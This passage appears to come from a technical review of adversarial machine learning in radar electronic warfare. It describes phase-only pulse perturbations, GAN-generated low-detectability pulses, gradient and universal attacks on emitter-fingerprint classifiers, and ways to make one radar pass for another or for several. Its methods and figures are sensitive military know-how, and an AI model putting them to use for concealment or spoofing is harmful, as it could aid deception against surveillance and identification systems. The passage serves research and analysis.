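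If an attack adds 0.06 + 0.08j to a sample with the value 1 + 0j, the sum has an amplitude of 1.063 and a phase of 4.3 degrees. A saturated amplifier restores the amplitude to 1 and keeps the phase, so the transmitted sample is about 0.997 + 0.075j, which retains most of the 0.08 but none of the 0.06. Because the attacker can change only the phase of each sample, the invented radar's 1 µs pulse offers 120 numbers to change instead of 240, and the attacker probably needs larger changes to get the same effect. Imposing the constant amplitude in every round of the optimisation would be better than leaving it to the amplifier at the end.

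Random phase changes of about 6 degrees cause the same mismatch loss as r = 1 per cent, and changes of about 18 degrees cause the same loss as r = 10 per cent.

Amplifiers also distort the waveform, and *Transmitter passband requirements for imaging radar* (2012) advises designers to expect errors in both amplitude and phase. Phase errors are easy to correct. A gentle slope in gain across the band harms a chirp less than several cycles of ripple. An operator who computes a perturbation for a perfect transmitter will therefore send a slightly different one, but a radar that records its own output can measure the difference.

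Changing the waveform from one pulse to the next also makes it harder for a radar to measure speed and suppress clutter, because both require comparing many pulses. Different waveforms have different sidelobes, so clutter that should look stationary fluctuates from pulse to pulse. Its energy then spreads over all speeds and can hide moving targets. Sahin and colleagues call this effect range-sidelobe modulation.

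Their own aim is to carry a message in the radar pulse. They add a data-dependent phase to a fixed chirp, so every pulse is different but all share the chirp. Smaller phase changes reduce the modulation of the sidelobes but cause more bit errors or require a lower data rate. Mismatched filters, designed to give nearly the same output for different pulses, also reduce the modulation. They tested the system in the open air. A designer who wants a radar to mislead a classifier faces the same trade-off between varying the pulses and limiting sidelobe modulation. The simplest solution is to keep one perturbation for a whole burst of pulses and change it only between bursts.

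### Pulses that blend into the background

A radar that can generate any waveform can use pulses designed from scratch instead of slightly altered standard ones. Ziemann and Metzler (2024) trained a network to produce whole pulses with a low probability of detection (LPD) by making them resemble the radio signals already present in the area. *Adaptive LPD Radar Waveform Design with Generative Deep Learning* appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Radar Systems* in 2025.

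The method is a generative adversarial network, in which two networks train against each other. The generator takes a list of random numbers z and a recent sample of the background, and outputs a pulse of 1,024 I/Q pairs. The second network, the critic, takes either such a pulse or a real piece of background and gives it a score. Training adjusts the critic to maximise

E[D(x)] − E[D(G(z))] − λE[(‖∇D‖ − 1)²],

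where x is real background, G(z) is a generated pulse, D is the critic's score and λ is a weight. The first two terms push the scores of real and generated signals apart. The last term keeps the slope of the score close to 1, since otherwise the critic could widen the gap just by multiplying all its scores.

With the critic's slope limited in this way, the gap approximates the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of the two kinds of signal. If each distribution is a heap of earth, this distance is the least work needed to reshape one heap into the other. Ziemann and Metzler trained the generator to shrink the gap, and updated the critic five times for every generator update to keep the critic well trained. In a first check with a background of simulated chirps, the generated chirps covered the same range of bandwidths in about the same proportions.

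A pulse that imitates the background perfectly could still be a poor radar pulse. To prevent this, Ziemann and Metzler added a second loss based on the ambiguity function,

A(τ, F) = ∫ s(t) e^(j2πFt) s*(t − τ) dt.

The ambiguity function is the output of the matched filter for an echo offset by a delay τ and a frequency shift F, such as the Doppler shift from a moving target. Its main peak is at τ = 0 and F = 0. The row with F = 0 also contains the range sidelobes, and the values at other frequency shifts show how easily the radar could mistake a moving target at one range for a target elsewhere.

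A chirp produces a slanted ridge in this function, because shifting a chirp in frequency has much the same effect as shifting it in time. For the BladeSEI sweep of 40 MHz in 50 µs, transmitted at 9.4 GHz, an aircraft approaching at 300 m/s would appear about 3.5 m from its true position, nearly one resolution cell. The usual ideal is a thumbtack shape, with one sharp spike and low values everywhere else.

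The ambiguity loss has two parts. One penalises a main peak below a target height but ignores any excess. The other penalises everything outside the peak, and multiplies the values in the row with F = 0 by 1,000 before squaring them, so that the generator cannot lower the other rows at the expense of the range sidelobes. The total is

L = L_W + ηL_ambig,

where L_W is the loss from the critic and η sets how much sensing counts. Ziemann and Metzler first trained the generator without the ambiguity loss, then ran 3,000 more iterations with it.

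### The test against a separate detector

A generator that fools its own critic might be exploiting only weaknesses specific to that critic. Ziemann and Metzler therefore trained a separate network, a ResNet-18, to decide whether a stretch of background contained a radar pulse. The background came from a public set of recordings of 24 communication modulations, with simulated channel effects. They used half the recordings to train the generator and the other half for the detector.

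For comparison, they added a wideband chirp and 22 simulated radar waveforms from a US Air Force dataset. All pulses had equal energy, so that they would have the same detection range. They set the maximum signal-to-background ratio at 0 dB, so no pulse was stronger than the background noise and signals combined with it. They trained the detector on 8,800 examples of each waveform, including the generated ones.

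At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the detector detected every conventional waveform more than 95 per cent of the time, except minimum-shift keying, a smooth phase modulation, which it detected 70 per cent of the time. It detected the generated pulses 19.5 per cent of the time. The abstract reports a reduction in detectability of up to 90 per cent. A fall from 99 to 19.5 per cent is a reduction of about 80 per cent, so the larger figure presumably comes from a more favourable comparison.

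The detector found 70.0 per cent of the generated pulses when its training data contained ten times as many of them, and 80.8 per cent when it contained a hundred times as many. An intelligence service would struggle to collect 88,000 labelled examples of a pulse designed to go unnoticed, though it might manage with a captured radar or with its own generator trained on similar background. Even the detector that found only 19.5 per cent had trained on thousands of generated pulses, an advantage a receiver would not have at a first encounter.

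A second detector looked for cyclostationarity, the regular statistical patterns that modulation leaves in a signal. It did no better than chance at low false-alarm rates on any waveform, so its failure to find the generated pulses is weak evidence that they are hard to detect.

Some radars already transmit random noise, which makes it a useful baseline for the generated pulses. Where the background was mostly noise, the detector found 13 per cent of the generated pulses and practically none of the noise pulses. In backgrounds with strong communication signals, it found 38.6 per cent of the generated pulses and 92.7 per cent of the noise pulses. A radar would therefore be harder to detect if it transmitted noise in a quiet area and generated pulses where there are other signals to imitate.

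### What the imitation costs

Ziemann and Metzler measured sensing by the width of the main peak, the highest range sidelobe as a share of the peak's amplitude, and the total of the ambiguity function away from zero Doppler. They also repeated the measurements with a background signal as strong as the echo:

| | Generated pulses | Generated, with background | Conventional pulses | Conventional, with background |
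|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width of main peak (samples) | 19.7 | 23.1 | 111.1 | 108.2 |
| Highest range sidelobe | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Total Doppler ambiguity | 1,576 | 10,984 | 2,345 | 42,553 |

The conventional waveforms were sampled 420 million times a second. At that rate, the generated pulses could separate targets about 7 m apart and the conventional ones about 40 m apart. Much of this advantage comes from bandwidth. In noisy backgrounds, the generated pulses occupied an average of 43 per cent of the sampling rate, compared with 4 per cent for the Air Force waveforms. In backgrounds with strong signals they occupied only 6 per cent, so the resolution of a radar using this method would change with its surroundings. Ziemann and Metzler suggest adding a bandwidth term to the loss.

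On average, the sidelobes were worse than those of the conventional pulses. A sidelobe with an amplitude of 0.25 relative to the main peak is only 12 dB below it. Pulses that imitated AM and FM signals worked especially poorly for sensing, and leaving out those two types of background improved the width of the main peak by 35 per cent and the sidelobes by 12 per cent.

Raising η narrows the main peak and lowers the sidelobes and the Doppler ambiguity, but makes the pulses easier to detect. At every setting tested, they were still harder to detect than the conventional waveforms. An operator could use a low η for a wide search and a higher one when separating two targets matters more than stealth.

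All these figures describe single pulses of about 2.4 µs. At 9.4 GHz, a pulse that short can distinguish speeds only about 6.5 km/s apart, so its Doppler ambiguity matters little for ships and aircraft. A real radar would compare many pulses, and differences between the generated pulses would make clutter harder to remove. If sidelobes 12 dB below the peak change at random over a burst of 64 pulses, the clutter they let through spreads over 64 speed channels and is about 30 dB below the original in each. A small drone over land may return much less than that. Repeating one generated pulse throughout the burst would solve this problem but give an eavesdropper a fixed pattern to look for.

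The transmitter is another obstacle, because the loss does not keep the amplitude constant and many communication signals vary in amplitude. If a pulse's peak power is four times its average, an amplifier limited by peak power can send only a quarter of the energy it could put into a constant pulse of the same length, which would cut detection range by 29 per cent. Saarinen, Rajamäki and Koivunen (2024) avoided this problem in *Generative Deep Synthesis of MIMO Sensing Waveforms with Desired Transmit Beampattern*. They used the same family of networks to create phase codes of constant amplitude for radars with several transmitters, and could also choose the directions in which the energy went. They mention harder interception as a possible use. Combining their constraint with a critic trained on background signals would be an obvious next step, though the network would then imitate signals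 of varying amplitude less well.

### Escaping detection and being misclassified

The generated pulses target the receiver's detection stage, while the perturbed ones target classification. A pulse that escapes detection never becomes a pulse descriptor word, so the receiver has nothing to sort or classify. If a perturbation only changes the classifier's label for a pulse, the receiver still has the pulse's arrival time, frequency and direction, and the crew still knows that some radar is pointing at them.

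*Stealth Signals* (2025), a study of covert communication, treats detection as a choice between two hypotheses, that the receiver is picking up only noise or that it is picking up noise and a transmission. The relevant measures are the probability of detecting a real transmission and the probability of a false alarm, which are separate from accuracy at identifying waveform types. A perturbation with 1 per cent of a pulse's energy may completely change the classifier's answer but barely change the reading of a detector that measures only power. A generated pulse can in principle evade both detection and correct classification, though Ziemann and Metzler did not test this. An ELINT receiver that does detect the pulse may take it for a communication signal and discard it.

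A receiver can also combine detections over time. Suppose the invented radar sends 1,000 generated pulses in a second and the detector catches 19.5 per cent of them. If the receiver tests every 2.4 µs window, it records 195 real pulses among about 4,100 false alarms. The real pulses are 1,000 µs apart, so if the receiver catches each one independently, it will catch both pulses in about 38 neighbouring pairs. Chance would produce about 45 more pairs with the same spacing, give or take 7, so a histogram of time differences would probably reveal the radar. To stay hidden for long, the radar would have to vary its timing too.

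*Covert Semantic Transmission in ISAC* (2026) accounts for this problem by requiring that the eavesdropper's best possible error rate, over K frames taken together, stay within a small margin ε of guessing. The longer this window is, the better each frame must be hidden. The method hides a message inside a radar signal, and the radar itself remains visible.

The receiver's location also matters, because Ziemann and Metzler's radar measures the background at its own location and assumes that the receiver picks up something similar. A receiver 100 km away picks up different transmitters, and with a directional antenna it can exclude most of them. *Stealth Signals* partly accounts for this by giving each eavesdropper its own channel, which the transmitter knows only through statistics or old measurements.

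### Perturbations that survive the channel

Small perturbations may no longer work after the signal has travelled and the receiver has processed it. The most detailed tests of this are in *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity*, the attack on jamming recognisers described earlier, where the jammer, rather than the radar, is trying to evade recognition. Xing, Dai and colleagues perturb the jammer's false echoes, which must still pass through the radar's matched filter and look like targets.

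The method's average transfer rate of 67 per cent across nine networks was 10.36 percentage points above that of the best earlier attack. Xing and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which produced the gain. Adding random time shifts to an ordinary attack with momentum raised its transfer rate from about 44 to 52.07 per cent, and adding random noise or phase rotation instead raised it to 65.19 per cent. Cutting the signal into segments was essential, because the full method reached only 47.26 per cent without it. Although transfer improved, success on the surrogate itself fell from 93.11 to 85.00 per cent.

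To test the attack under distortion, they selected 256 signals on which it had already worked. The same ResNet-18 was both surrogate and target. They shifted each signal by up to 30 of its 2,000 samples, rotated its phase by any angle, or added noise until the signal was 5 dB stronger than the noise. They counted only signals that the network still recognised when distorted without the perturbation, so errors caused by the distortion alone did not inflate the score.

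With time shifts and phase rotation, the attack's success rate stayed at 100 per cent at every setting, while earlier attacks fell to about 72 per cent at some settings. This is good evidence that averaging over distortions works, although the attack was trained on the same kinds of distortion. It does not show that a perturbation still works after both distortion and a change of network, as a black-box attacker would need it to.

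The result for noise is harder to interpret. Xing and colleagues report that as noise increased, the attack's success rate fell along with the network's accuracy on unperturbed signals, which they describe as an upper limit. But their definition of success excludes signals that the network would misclassify because of noise alone, so the rate could stay at 100 per cent at any noise level. Either they plotted a different measure, or the perturbation became less effective as noise increased.

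They checked the matched filter with one type of jamming, a group of false targets made from a 20 µs chirp of 10 MHz. The loss in the peak was 0.000 dB. This agrees with the arithmetic at the start of this section, because they added the perturbation without reducing the signal's amplitude, and an uncorrelated addition doesn't change the peak. With a fixed energy budget, the loss would be about 0.02 dB for a signal that fills the recording at full amplitude.

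Away from the peaks, the average level rose by 5.8 dB, to almost four times the power. Xing and colleagues call this minor and say that a radar detector that adjusts its threshold to the surrounding noise would tolerate it, but they did not run such a detector. A higher floor may do no harm when the signal comes from a jammer, and may even help, but it would be a drawback for a radar perturbing its own pulse, because the echo from a weak target near a strong one would need almost four times the power to stand out. The rise might be smaller in practice, since the noise in a real receiver could already be above the simulated floor.

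All of this was simulated at baseband, so the signals existed only as I/Q samples and were never transmitted. Xing and colleagues leave hardware tests, reflections and the Doppler effects of fast platforms to future work. They also note that the attack is too slow for a jammer that must respond within microseconds, because each signal took about 0.8 seconds to compute. A radar, however, selects its own pulses, so it could compute its perturbations before a mission.

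### A hardware test from communications

Researchers working on communication signals had begun using hardware some years earlier. Like Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller's study, *The Best Defense Is a Good Offense* (2019) and *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications* (2019) deal with transmitters that disguise their own modulation. The second weighs the attack's success against the bit errors it causes at the friendly receiver.

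Xie, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Interception Waveform*, looked for the smallest perturbation that would fool the network. Their algorithm adjusts the perturbation's direction and size separately. In each round, it turns the direction towards the gradient. It also shrinks the perturbation by 5 per cent if the current signal already fools the network and enlarges it by 5 per cent if not, which keeps the size close to the minimum needed.

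The target was a ResNet that recognised 24 modulations with up to 94 per cent accuracy, and the attackers had full access to it. In simulation without channel noise, 100 rounds of the attack reduced accuracy to almost 0 with a perturbation of about 1 per cent of the signal's energy. An earlier attack with the same perturbation energy had reduced accuracy to 50 per cent.

These minimal perturbations failed once Xie, Tan and colleagues added noise after the attack. A signal that has only just crossed the boundary between two classes is easily pushed back, and they also suspected that 100 rounds had fitted the perturbation too closely to one exact input. They cut the rounds to 10 and multiplied the resulting perturbation by 10. Accuracy fell to about 15 per cent, with a perturbation of about 10 per cent of the signal's energy. Rounding the samples to 8 bits, as real equipment does, raised accuracy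 to about 22 per cent.

They then sent the signals through software-defined radios, which use software to generate and receive waveforms. When the signal was strong, the network recognised about 80 per cent of the unaltered signals and about 15 per cent of the altered ones. They did not report whether the signals travelled through the air or a cable. They did not measure bit errors at the friendly receiver, but inferred that communication would remain reliable because the perturbation was small.

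Moving from simulation to hardware would have raised a radar's mismatch loss from 0.04 to 0.41 dB, which is still small. The sidelobes could rise by 10 dB, and a saturated transmitter would remove part of the perturbation.

The receiver may remove another part of the perturbation. *Dual-Domain Constraints* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2025) simulated an eavesdropper who filters a communication signal to the signal's band before classifying it, as most receivers do. It tested four standard attacks, each with 1 per cent of the signal's energy, on a network that recognised 26 modulations. The attacks succeeded 92 to 98 per cent of the time without the filter and 41 to 45 per cent with it. The filter passed 135 of the recording's 200 kHz, so it removed only about a third of the perturbation's energy, but the success rate fell by more than half.

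Wen and colleagues then filtered the gradient in every round of the attack, which concentrated the perturbation inside the signal's band. They kept only the changes at the samples that most influenced the network. The attack's success rate was 92.8 per cent without the receiver's filter and 90.2 per cent with it, and it stayed at about 88 per cent or higher with three other filter designs and somewhat wider bands. The attack still required full access to the network. Wen and colleagues left fading, the fluctuation in signal strength caused by reflections, for later study. *Secure Communication via Modulation Order Confusion* (2026) cites earlier work in which perturbations designed without accounting for fading had no effect.

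Even without an eavesdropper's filter, a radar would have good reason to keep its perturbation inside the band of its own pulse. Energy outside that band is lost in the radar's own receiver and can interfere with other users of the spectrum.

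## Recognising an individual radar, and disguising it

Specific emitter identification (SEI) relies on small hardware differences between radars of the same type, which exist even when the radars send pulses with the same frequency, width, timing and modulation. These differences form a transmitter's fingerprint.

The fingerprint matters most when a radar changes its programmed parameters. White and colleagues point out that a software-defined radar can change them from pulse to pulse, which defeats sorting by frequency, pulse width and pulse interval. They add that one such platform might imitate several radars at once. Changing the program doesn't change the hardware, so the fingerprint remains. The two false radars that an equal-sum stagger creates, for example, would have the same fingerprint, and a receiver that could measure it might rejoin them.

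An operator might want to disguise a radar's fingerprint so that the receiver no longer recognises the radar, mistakes it for a particular other radar, or counts it as several. The technical requirements for the transmitter differ greatly between these aims.

### Where the fingerprint comes from

A modern transmitter computes its waveform as I/Q samples, converts them to a voltage, shifts the result up to the radar's frequency with an oscillator, filters it and amplifies it. Every stage adds small errors. If the I and Q branches differ in gain by 1 per cent, a mirror image of the signal appears on the other side of the centre frequency, 46 dB weaker than the signal. The oscillator is never exactly on frequency, and its phase wanders randomly. An offset of one part in a million at 9.4 GHz is 9.4 kHz, which shifts the phase by nearly half a cycle during a 50 µs pulse. The filter passes some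 frequencies slightly more strongly than others, and this shows up in a chirp because it sweeps through them. Near full power, the amplifier compresses the signal and shifts its phase. The edges of the pulse show how quickly the transmitter switches on and off.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Specific Radar Emitter Identification*, review how researchers have measured these traces. They rate the unintended change of phase during a pulse as the most informative curve, followed by frequency and then amplitude. Amplitude is the easiest to measure, but noise and the atmosphere distort it. The rising edge of the amplitude curve is fairly stable even when there are reflections, presumably because the direct signal arrives before them. They also caution that an experiment can show that units differ without proving that the suspected component causes the difference.

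The review describes the unintended modulation as impossible to avoid, remove or forge. That was reasonable when a radar's tube largely determined the shape of its pulse, but a transmitter that can send almost any list of samples gives an attacker more control over that shape.

### Twelve radios from one batch

The best public test on radar pulses is BladeSEI, a set of recordings that White and colleagues made of twelve BladeRF software-defined radios. They bought all twelve in one batch to keep the differences between units small. Each radio sent a 10 µs unmodulated pulse and a 50 µs chirp, 1,000 times a second, through a small laboratory amplifier and a dish antenna. Four receiver channels, with different combinations of antenna and amplifier, recorded the pulses at the same time. The team recorded one session and repeated it the next day. For a third session, they put the radios on a hot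 plate at 70 °C and let them transmit for about five minutes before recording.

The radios were easier to tell apart because the team limited their analogue filters to a bandwidth of 20 MHz, although the chirp covers 40 MHz. For its first and last 12.5 µs, the chirp is therefore outside the band that the filters are meant to pass, where their response varies more from unit to unit. The unmodulated pulse is 10 MHz from the centre frequency, at the edge of that band. Radar designers normally choose a filter wide enough for the waveform, so the filters probably contribute more to these fingerprints than they would in a real radar. However, the recordings lack the effects of the high-power tube or amplifier that adds much of a real radar's fingerprint.

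White and colleagues trained two kinds of convolutional network, ResNet and Inception, on a single receiver channel from the first session. They used up to 1,000 pulses per radio, kept a fifth of them for testing, and added noise to obtain signal-to-noise ratios from 0 to 30 dB. They measured performance by macro-F1, the average of the twelve radios' F1 scores. Guessing would give about 0.08.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | ResNet, unmodulated pulse | ResNet, chirp | Inception, unmodulated pulse | Inception, chirp |
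|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 dB | above 0.98 | above 0.98 | above 0.95 | above 0.95 |
| 10 dB | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| 0 dB | near chance | near chance | near chance | near chance |

A simpler method, which reduced each pulse to 50 numbers and compared it with its five nearest neighbours, scored only 0.56 on the chirp even at 30 dB.

Fingerprinting therefore needs a strong signal. The power that an intercept receiver picks up falls with the square of distance, so a drop from 25 to 10 dB corresponds to moving 5.6 times further away. The receiver can recover some of this loss by aligning and averaging pulses. Averaging 100 identical pulses lowers the noise by 20 dB. A radar that changes its waveform with every pulse would prevent this. White and colleagues tested only single pulses.

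The high scores may also be partly due to how the pulses were recorded. Each radio's training and test pulses came from the same four seconds, so the network could have used features specific to those seconds, such as the oscillator's exact frequency at the time. White and colleagues warn that networks can learn such features of a session or receiver instead of the transmitter. They did not test whether the network still recognises the radios on another day, on another receiver channel or at another temperature, although the dataset makes all three tests possible.

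### Fingerprints that do not stay put

Experience elsewhere suggests those tests will be hard to pass. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Survey of Cross-scenario Specific Emitter Identification Technology* that a measured fingerprint mixes traces of the transmitter, the receiver and the surroundings. They report that accuracy falls sharply once the data are more than three months old. Changing the receiver also distorts the fingerprint, which is a particular problem for navies and air forces, whose ships and aircraft carry many different receivers.

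Changing the waveform can have a similar effect. Pang, Wang and Zheng (2025), in *A Specific Emitter Identification Algorithm for Variable Modulation Radar Emitters*, found that a network trained to ignore differences between modulations still recognised individual radars much less reliably when the modulation changed. They added a variational autoencoder to it, a network that compresses the features and reconstructs them, and reached an average accuracy of more than 94 per cent at 10 dB. Such methods usually need some unlabelled pulses with the new modulation for training, which the receiver must first intercept.

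An operator who only wants to avoid recognition may therefore not need an adversarial attack. Replacing an amplifier or switching to a waveform that the other side has never recorded might be enough. But neither lets the operator choose which name the receiver reports.

### Attacks on the classifier's input

Gradient attacks offer more control, and fingerprint classifiers seem especially vulnerable to them because they rely on faint details that an equally faint perturbation can outweigh. *Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Specific Emitter Identification under Adversarial Attacks*, from 2022, tested such attacks on recordings of 20 real emitters, with 241 to 417 samples of each. An attacker with full access to the network could cut accuracy from 99 per cent to below 10 per cent with a perturbation 25 dB below the signal, or 0.3 per cent of its power. White noise of the same strength reduced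 accuracy much less. Weaker perturbations were enough in a second test on 20 simulated transmitters, which differed from each other even less than the real ones.

The most thorough study of this kind used communication devices. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded 20 LoRa radios, low-power devices that connect sensors and similar equipment, from two metres away in an office. A LoRa packet begins with eight identical chirps, so it looks more like a chirped radar signal than most communication signals do, although its bandwidth is only 125 kHz. The classifiers took as input a form of spectrogram that suppresses propagation effects.

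Without an attack, a convolutional network told ten of these radios apart with 97.6 per cent accuracy. Projected gradient descent reduced this to 5.2 per cent with a perturbation 30 dB below the signal, while equally strong white noise had hardly any effect. Making the network mistake other radios for one chosen radio took more power. At 30 dB below the signal, the network assigned only 21.3 per cent of packets to the chosen radio, and this appears to include that radio's own packets, about a tenth of the total. The share rose to 71.6 per cent at 25 dB below the signal and 98.9 per cent at 5 dB below, where the perturbation has almost a third of the signal's power.

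These attacks compute a new perturbation for every recorded packet, which a radar's operator cannot do for a distant receiver. A universal perturbation v, which works on many different inputs, is a better fit. The attacker goes through a set of recordings x and, whenever the surrogate still gives x + v the same name as x, updates

v ← P(v + Δ),

where Δ is a small step that pushes x + v across the nearest boundary between classes and P keeps v within the size limit. After enough recordings, one v changes the answer for most of them.

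The success rate of the universal perturbations levelled off at 90 per cent. Ma, Zhang and colleagues explain that a strong universal perturbation makes the network label every packet as coming from the same radio, which is still correct for one radio in ten. The same effect probably explains the rates near two thirds in the 2023 experiment with three waveforms.

Universal perturbations also transferred fairly well. They succeeded 87 to 90 per cent of the time between recurrent networks, and 49 to 87 per cent of the time between recurrent and convolutional networks. In the hardest test, the attacker's network was of a different type from the victim's and was trained on a different group of ten radios. A perturbation 18 dB below the signal (1.6 per cent of its power) still fooled the victim 81.7 per cent of the time, whereas white noise caused errors in well under 1 per cent of packets. This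 test also simulated an outsider who transmits on top of someone else's packet and needs the first two chirps to synchronise. A radar that alters its own pulses would not have that difficulty.

However, Ma, Zhang and colleagues added all their perturbations digitally to the classifier's input. The recorded packets came from real hardware, but the perturbations were never transmitted. Because the input was a processed spectrogram, transmitting a perturbation would also require a way to recover a signal from the altered image.

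In *SLPA*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) attack spectrograms by changing only a single line of pixels, which might make that step easier. A line along the time axis resembles a weak tone at one frequency, and a line along the frequency axis resembles a brief click across the whole band. A transmitter can approximate either, but cannot produce an exact single line. Ma, Zhang and colleagues note that the attacker must also query the victim's classifier, which a radar cannot do.

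### Escaping recognition through real hardware

When a radar sends an altered pulse, its own hardware acts on the alteration too. Let s be the programmed samples and g the effect of the transmitter, so that the unaltered pulse leaves the antenna as g(s). An attack on a recording of that pulse yields a perturbation δ. The radar can add δ only to s, before the hardware acts, and for a small perturbation the result is approximately

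g(s + δ) ≈ g(s) + Jδ,

where J describes how the transmitter changes small additions to its input. The original fingerprint is still there in the first term. The second term is a slightly distorted version of the perturbation.

An operator who only wants to keep a radar from being recognised can usually tolerate this distortion. If the hardware changes the perturbation by 1 per cent, it still reaches the receiver largely intact. A saturated amplifier or a narrow filter removes more of it, so the operator has to account for both when calculating the perturbation.

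Perturbations at the strengths that worked against the LoRa classifiers also degrade the radar's own performance only slightly. A perturbation with 0.1 per cent of the pulse's energy causes a mismatch loss of about 0.004 dB, and the worst sidelobe it adds is 30 dB below the peak. It is harder to make the perturbation survive propagation and transfer to an unknown classifier, as it is for attacks on waveform classifiers.

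### Passing for a particular set

To imitate another set, the radar has to do more than add something to its own fingerprint. If its transmitter is A and the other set's is B, it needs samples s′ for which

g_A(s′) ≈ g_B(s).

It must cancel its own errors and reproduce B's, and any remaining error must be smaller than the difference between the two sets.

Replaying a recording of B through A does not achieve this. Suppose that each transmitter distorts the pulse by 1 per cent of its amplitude, in unrelated ways, so that A and B differ by about 1.4 per cent. A perfect recording of B, replayed through A, carries A's distortion as well as B's and so differs from the real B by 1 per cent. If the receiver that made the recording adds another unrelated distortion of 1 per cent, the replay differs from B by about 1.4 per cent, as much as A's own pulse does.

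The operator can do better by measuring A's errors and programming the opposite of them into the waveform. This works for errors that repeat with every pulse, such as uneven filtering or a gain difference between I and Q, but not for random errors such as the oscillator's phase noise, which the operator can easily increase but cannot subtract in advance. A transmitter can also make a pulse rise more slowly, but not faster than its hardware allows. A clean transmitter can therefore imitate a poor one more easily than the reverse. Older radars that use a magnetron, a tube that generates the pulse itself, give the operator hardly any control over these details.

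Reising, Tyler and colleagues tested imitation with real transmissions in *Improved RF Fingerprint-based Identity Verification*, though with Wi-Fi, not radar. Their attackers used one of two software-defined radios, costing about $4,000 and $470, to impersonate eight Wi-Fi adapters. They replayed recorded signals, or passed their own through an autoencoder or the generator of a generative adversarial network. The eight adapters and three methods gave 24 attacks per radio. The receiver checked whether a signal matched the adapter that the sender claimed to be, rather than choosing among all eight. The signal was 9 dB above the noise.

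An attack counted as a success if the receiver accepted more than 10 per cent of the forged signals. When the researchers scaled all signals to the same energy, 5 of the 24 attacks with the expensive radio succeeded, with 20 to 35 per cent of forgeries accepted. Only one attack with the cheap radio succeeded, with 14.5 per cent accepted. Without the scaling, the best result for the expensive radio was 46 per cent. The receiver therefore rejected most forgeries even in the successful attacks, and better hardware gave the attacker better results.

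Reising and colleagues also had the receiver correlate each part of the Wi-Fi signal with an ideal copy before extracting the fingerprint. It then rejected 45 of the 48 attacks, but the cheap radio imitated one of the adapters much more successfully, with acceptance rates of up to 47.2 per cent. An ELINT receiver would first have to estimate the ideal pulse, because a radar's waveform does not follow a published standard.

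Earlier attempts at imitation had often gone better, partly because the conditions were easier. Reising and colleagues point out that in two of them the attacker and the victims used the same model of radio. That is a weakness in a test of Wi-Fi security, but it may be realistic for radar, since a navy might want one of its radars to pass for another of the same type. *SATversary* (2025) describes an earlier attack that learned to imitate a transmitter using only whether the classifier accepted each attempt. The paper's own attacks on the fingerprints of satellite transmitters only need to fool the classifier, not copy the hardware perfectly. A radar could use the same approach, but its operator would not find out whether an attempt had succeeded.

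A second receiver on the attacker's side can replace some of that feedback. *Collusion-Driven Impersonation Attack on Channel-Resistant RF Fingerprinting* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests this in simulations of communication devices. The receiver picks up signals from both the attacker and the target, extracts the same features as the victim, runs the same classifier, and sends the attacker a measure of how the two signals differ. The attacker trains a variational autoencoder on this feedback until the difference is small. The training signals pass through the attacker's own hardware, so the attacker doesn't need to know what errors that hardware adds.

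The feature is the logarithm of the signal's power at each frequency, minus the average. Taking the logarithm turns the effect of propagation into a separate term, which subtracting the average is meant to remove. The attack succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time under most simulated conditions, which included noise, reflections and Doppler shift. However, if the average is over frequency, as the formula suggests, subtracting it removes only a loss that is the same at every frequency. Reflections strengthen some frequencies and weaken others, so their effect would remain in the feature and vary between receivers.

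Part of this arrangement suits a radar operator, who often owns the radar to be imitated and so can easily record it at close range and place a good receiver near both radars. It is harder to learn the enemy's features and classifier, which Xu and colleagues assume the attacker knows. As a substitute, they suggest a surrogate trained partly on intercepted signals, but an operator can't learn which fingerprints an enemy has stored by intercepting signals.

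### Appearing as several sets

To look like several radars, a single radar needs a different fingerprint for each and must keep each one constant for as long as the receiver is listening. If the alterations changed at random, the fingerprint might be unreadable, and the receiver might then sort the pulses by other means.

The disguise would also have to match the timing. To support the two false trains of an equal-sum stagger, the operator would apply one alteration to every pulse in the first train and a different one to every pulse in the second. The radar's real fingerprint would remain in both, so a receiver that looked for features common to both trains might still connect them. Imitating two real radars would avoid this, but the radar would have to cancel its own errors separately for each imitation.

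None of the attacks described above attempted this. The closest evidence comes from Ma, Zhang and colleagues, who chose each of their ten LoRa radios in turn as the target. With perturbations 5 dB below the signal, the networks assigned most packets to the target radio, so the same transmitter could be identified as any of the ten. Perturbations of that strength would be far too strong for a radar, because the mismatch loss would be 1.2 dB and an added sidelobe could be only 5 dB below the peak. At 25 dB below the signal, the loss would be negligible, but more of the pulses would get a false name other than the intended one, and the pulse trains would start to mix.

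Switching back and forth between two alterations also makes clutter harder to suppress, unless the radar processes the two pulse trains separately, with fewer pulses in each. Both trains would still arrive from the same direction, but a warship usually carries several radars, so that alone would not expose the deception.

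## A radar that hides what it is trying to do

An observer can correctly sort a radar's pulses, recognise its waveform and identify its type without knowing what its operator is trying to do. A multifunction radar switches between search, tracking and other modes. Which mode it uses and how precisely it measures each target depend on what its operator wants. An observer who works out that aim can predict what the radar will do next and jam it more effectively, so the operator may want to disguise these choices as well as the pulses.

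### From modes to aims

Analysts often model a multifunction radar as a system that moves between hidden states. For an early multifunction radar called Mercury, they treated short groups of pulses as words and wrote a probabilistic grammar for combining them. A hidden Markov model is simpler, because the next state depends only on the current one. In *Bayesian Non-parametric Hidden Markov Model for Agile Radar Pulse Sequences Streaming Analysis*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2023) give each pulse interval its own state, so a stagger of 2, 3 and 5 units becomes three states in a fixed cycle. Their method estimates the number of states from the pulses and reports a change of mode once the evidence passes a threshold. A lower threshold gives an earlier warning but more false alarms.

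Recurrent neural networks process pulses in order and keep a summary of the earlier ones. They can also recognise modes, if analysts have labelled examples to train them on. But neither approach explains why the radar chose a mode.

An observer can look for that explanation with inverse reinforcement learning, which takes recorded behaviour and finds a reward that would account for it. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which the learned jammers described earlier use to find behaviour that earns a given reward. The inverse method works best when the observer sees the radar respond to many different situations, which a target can create by manoeuvring.

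### A test from economics

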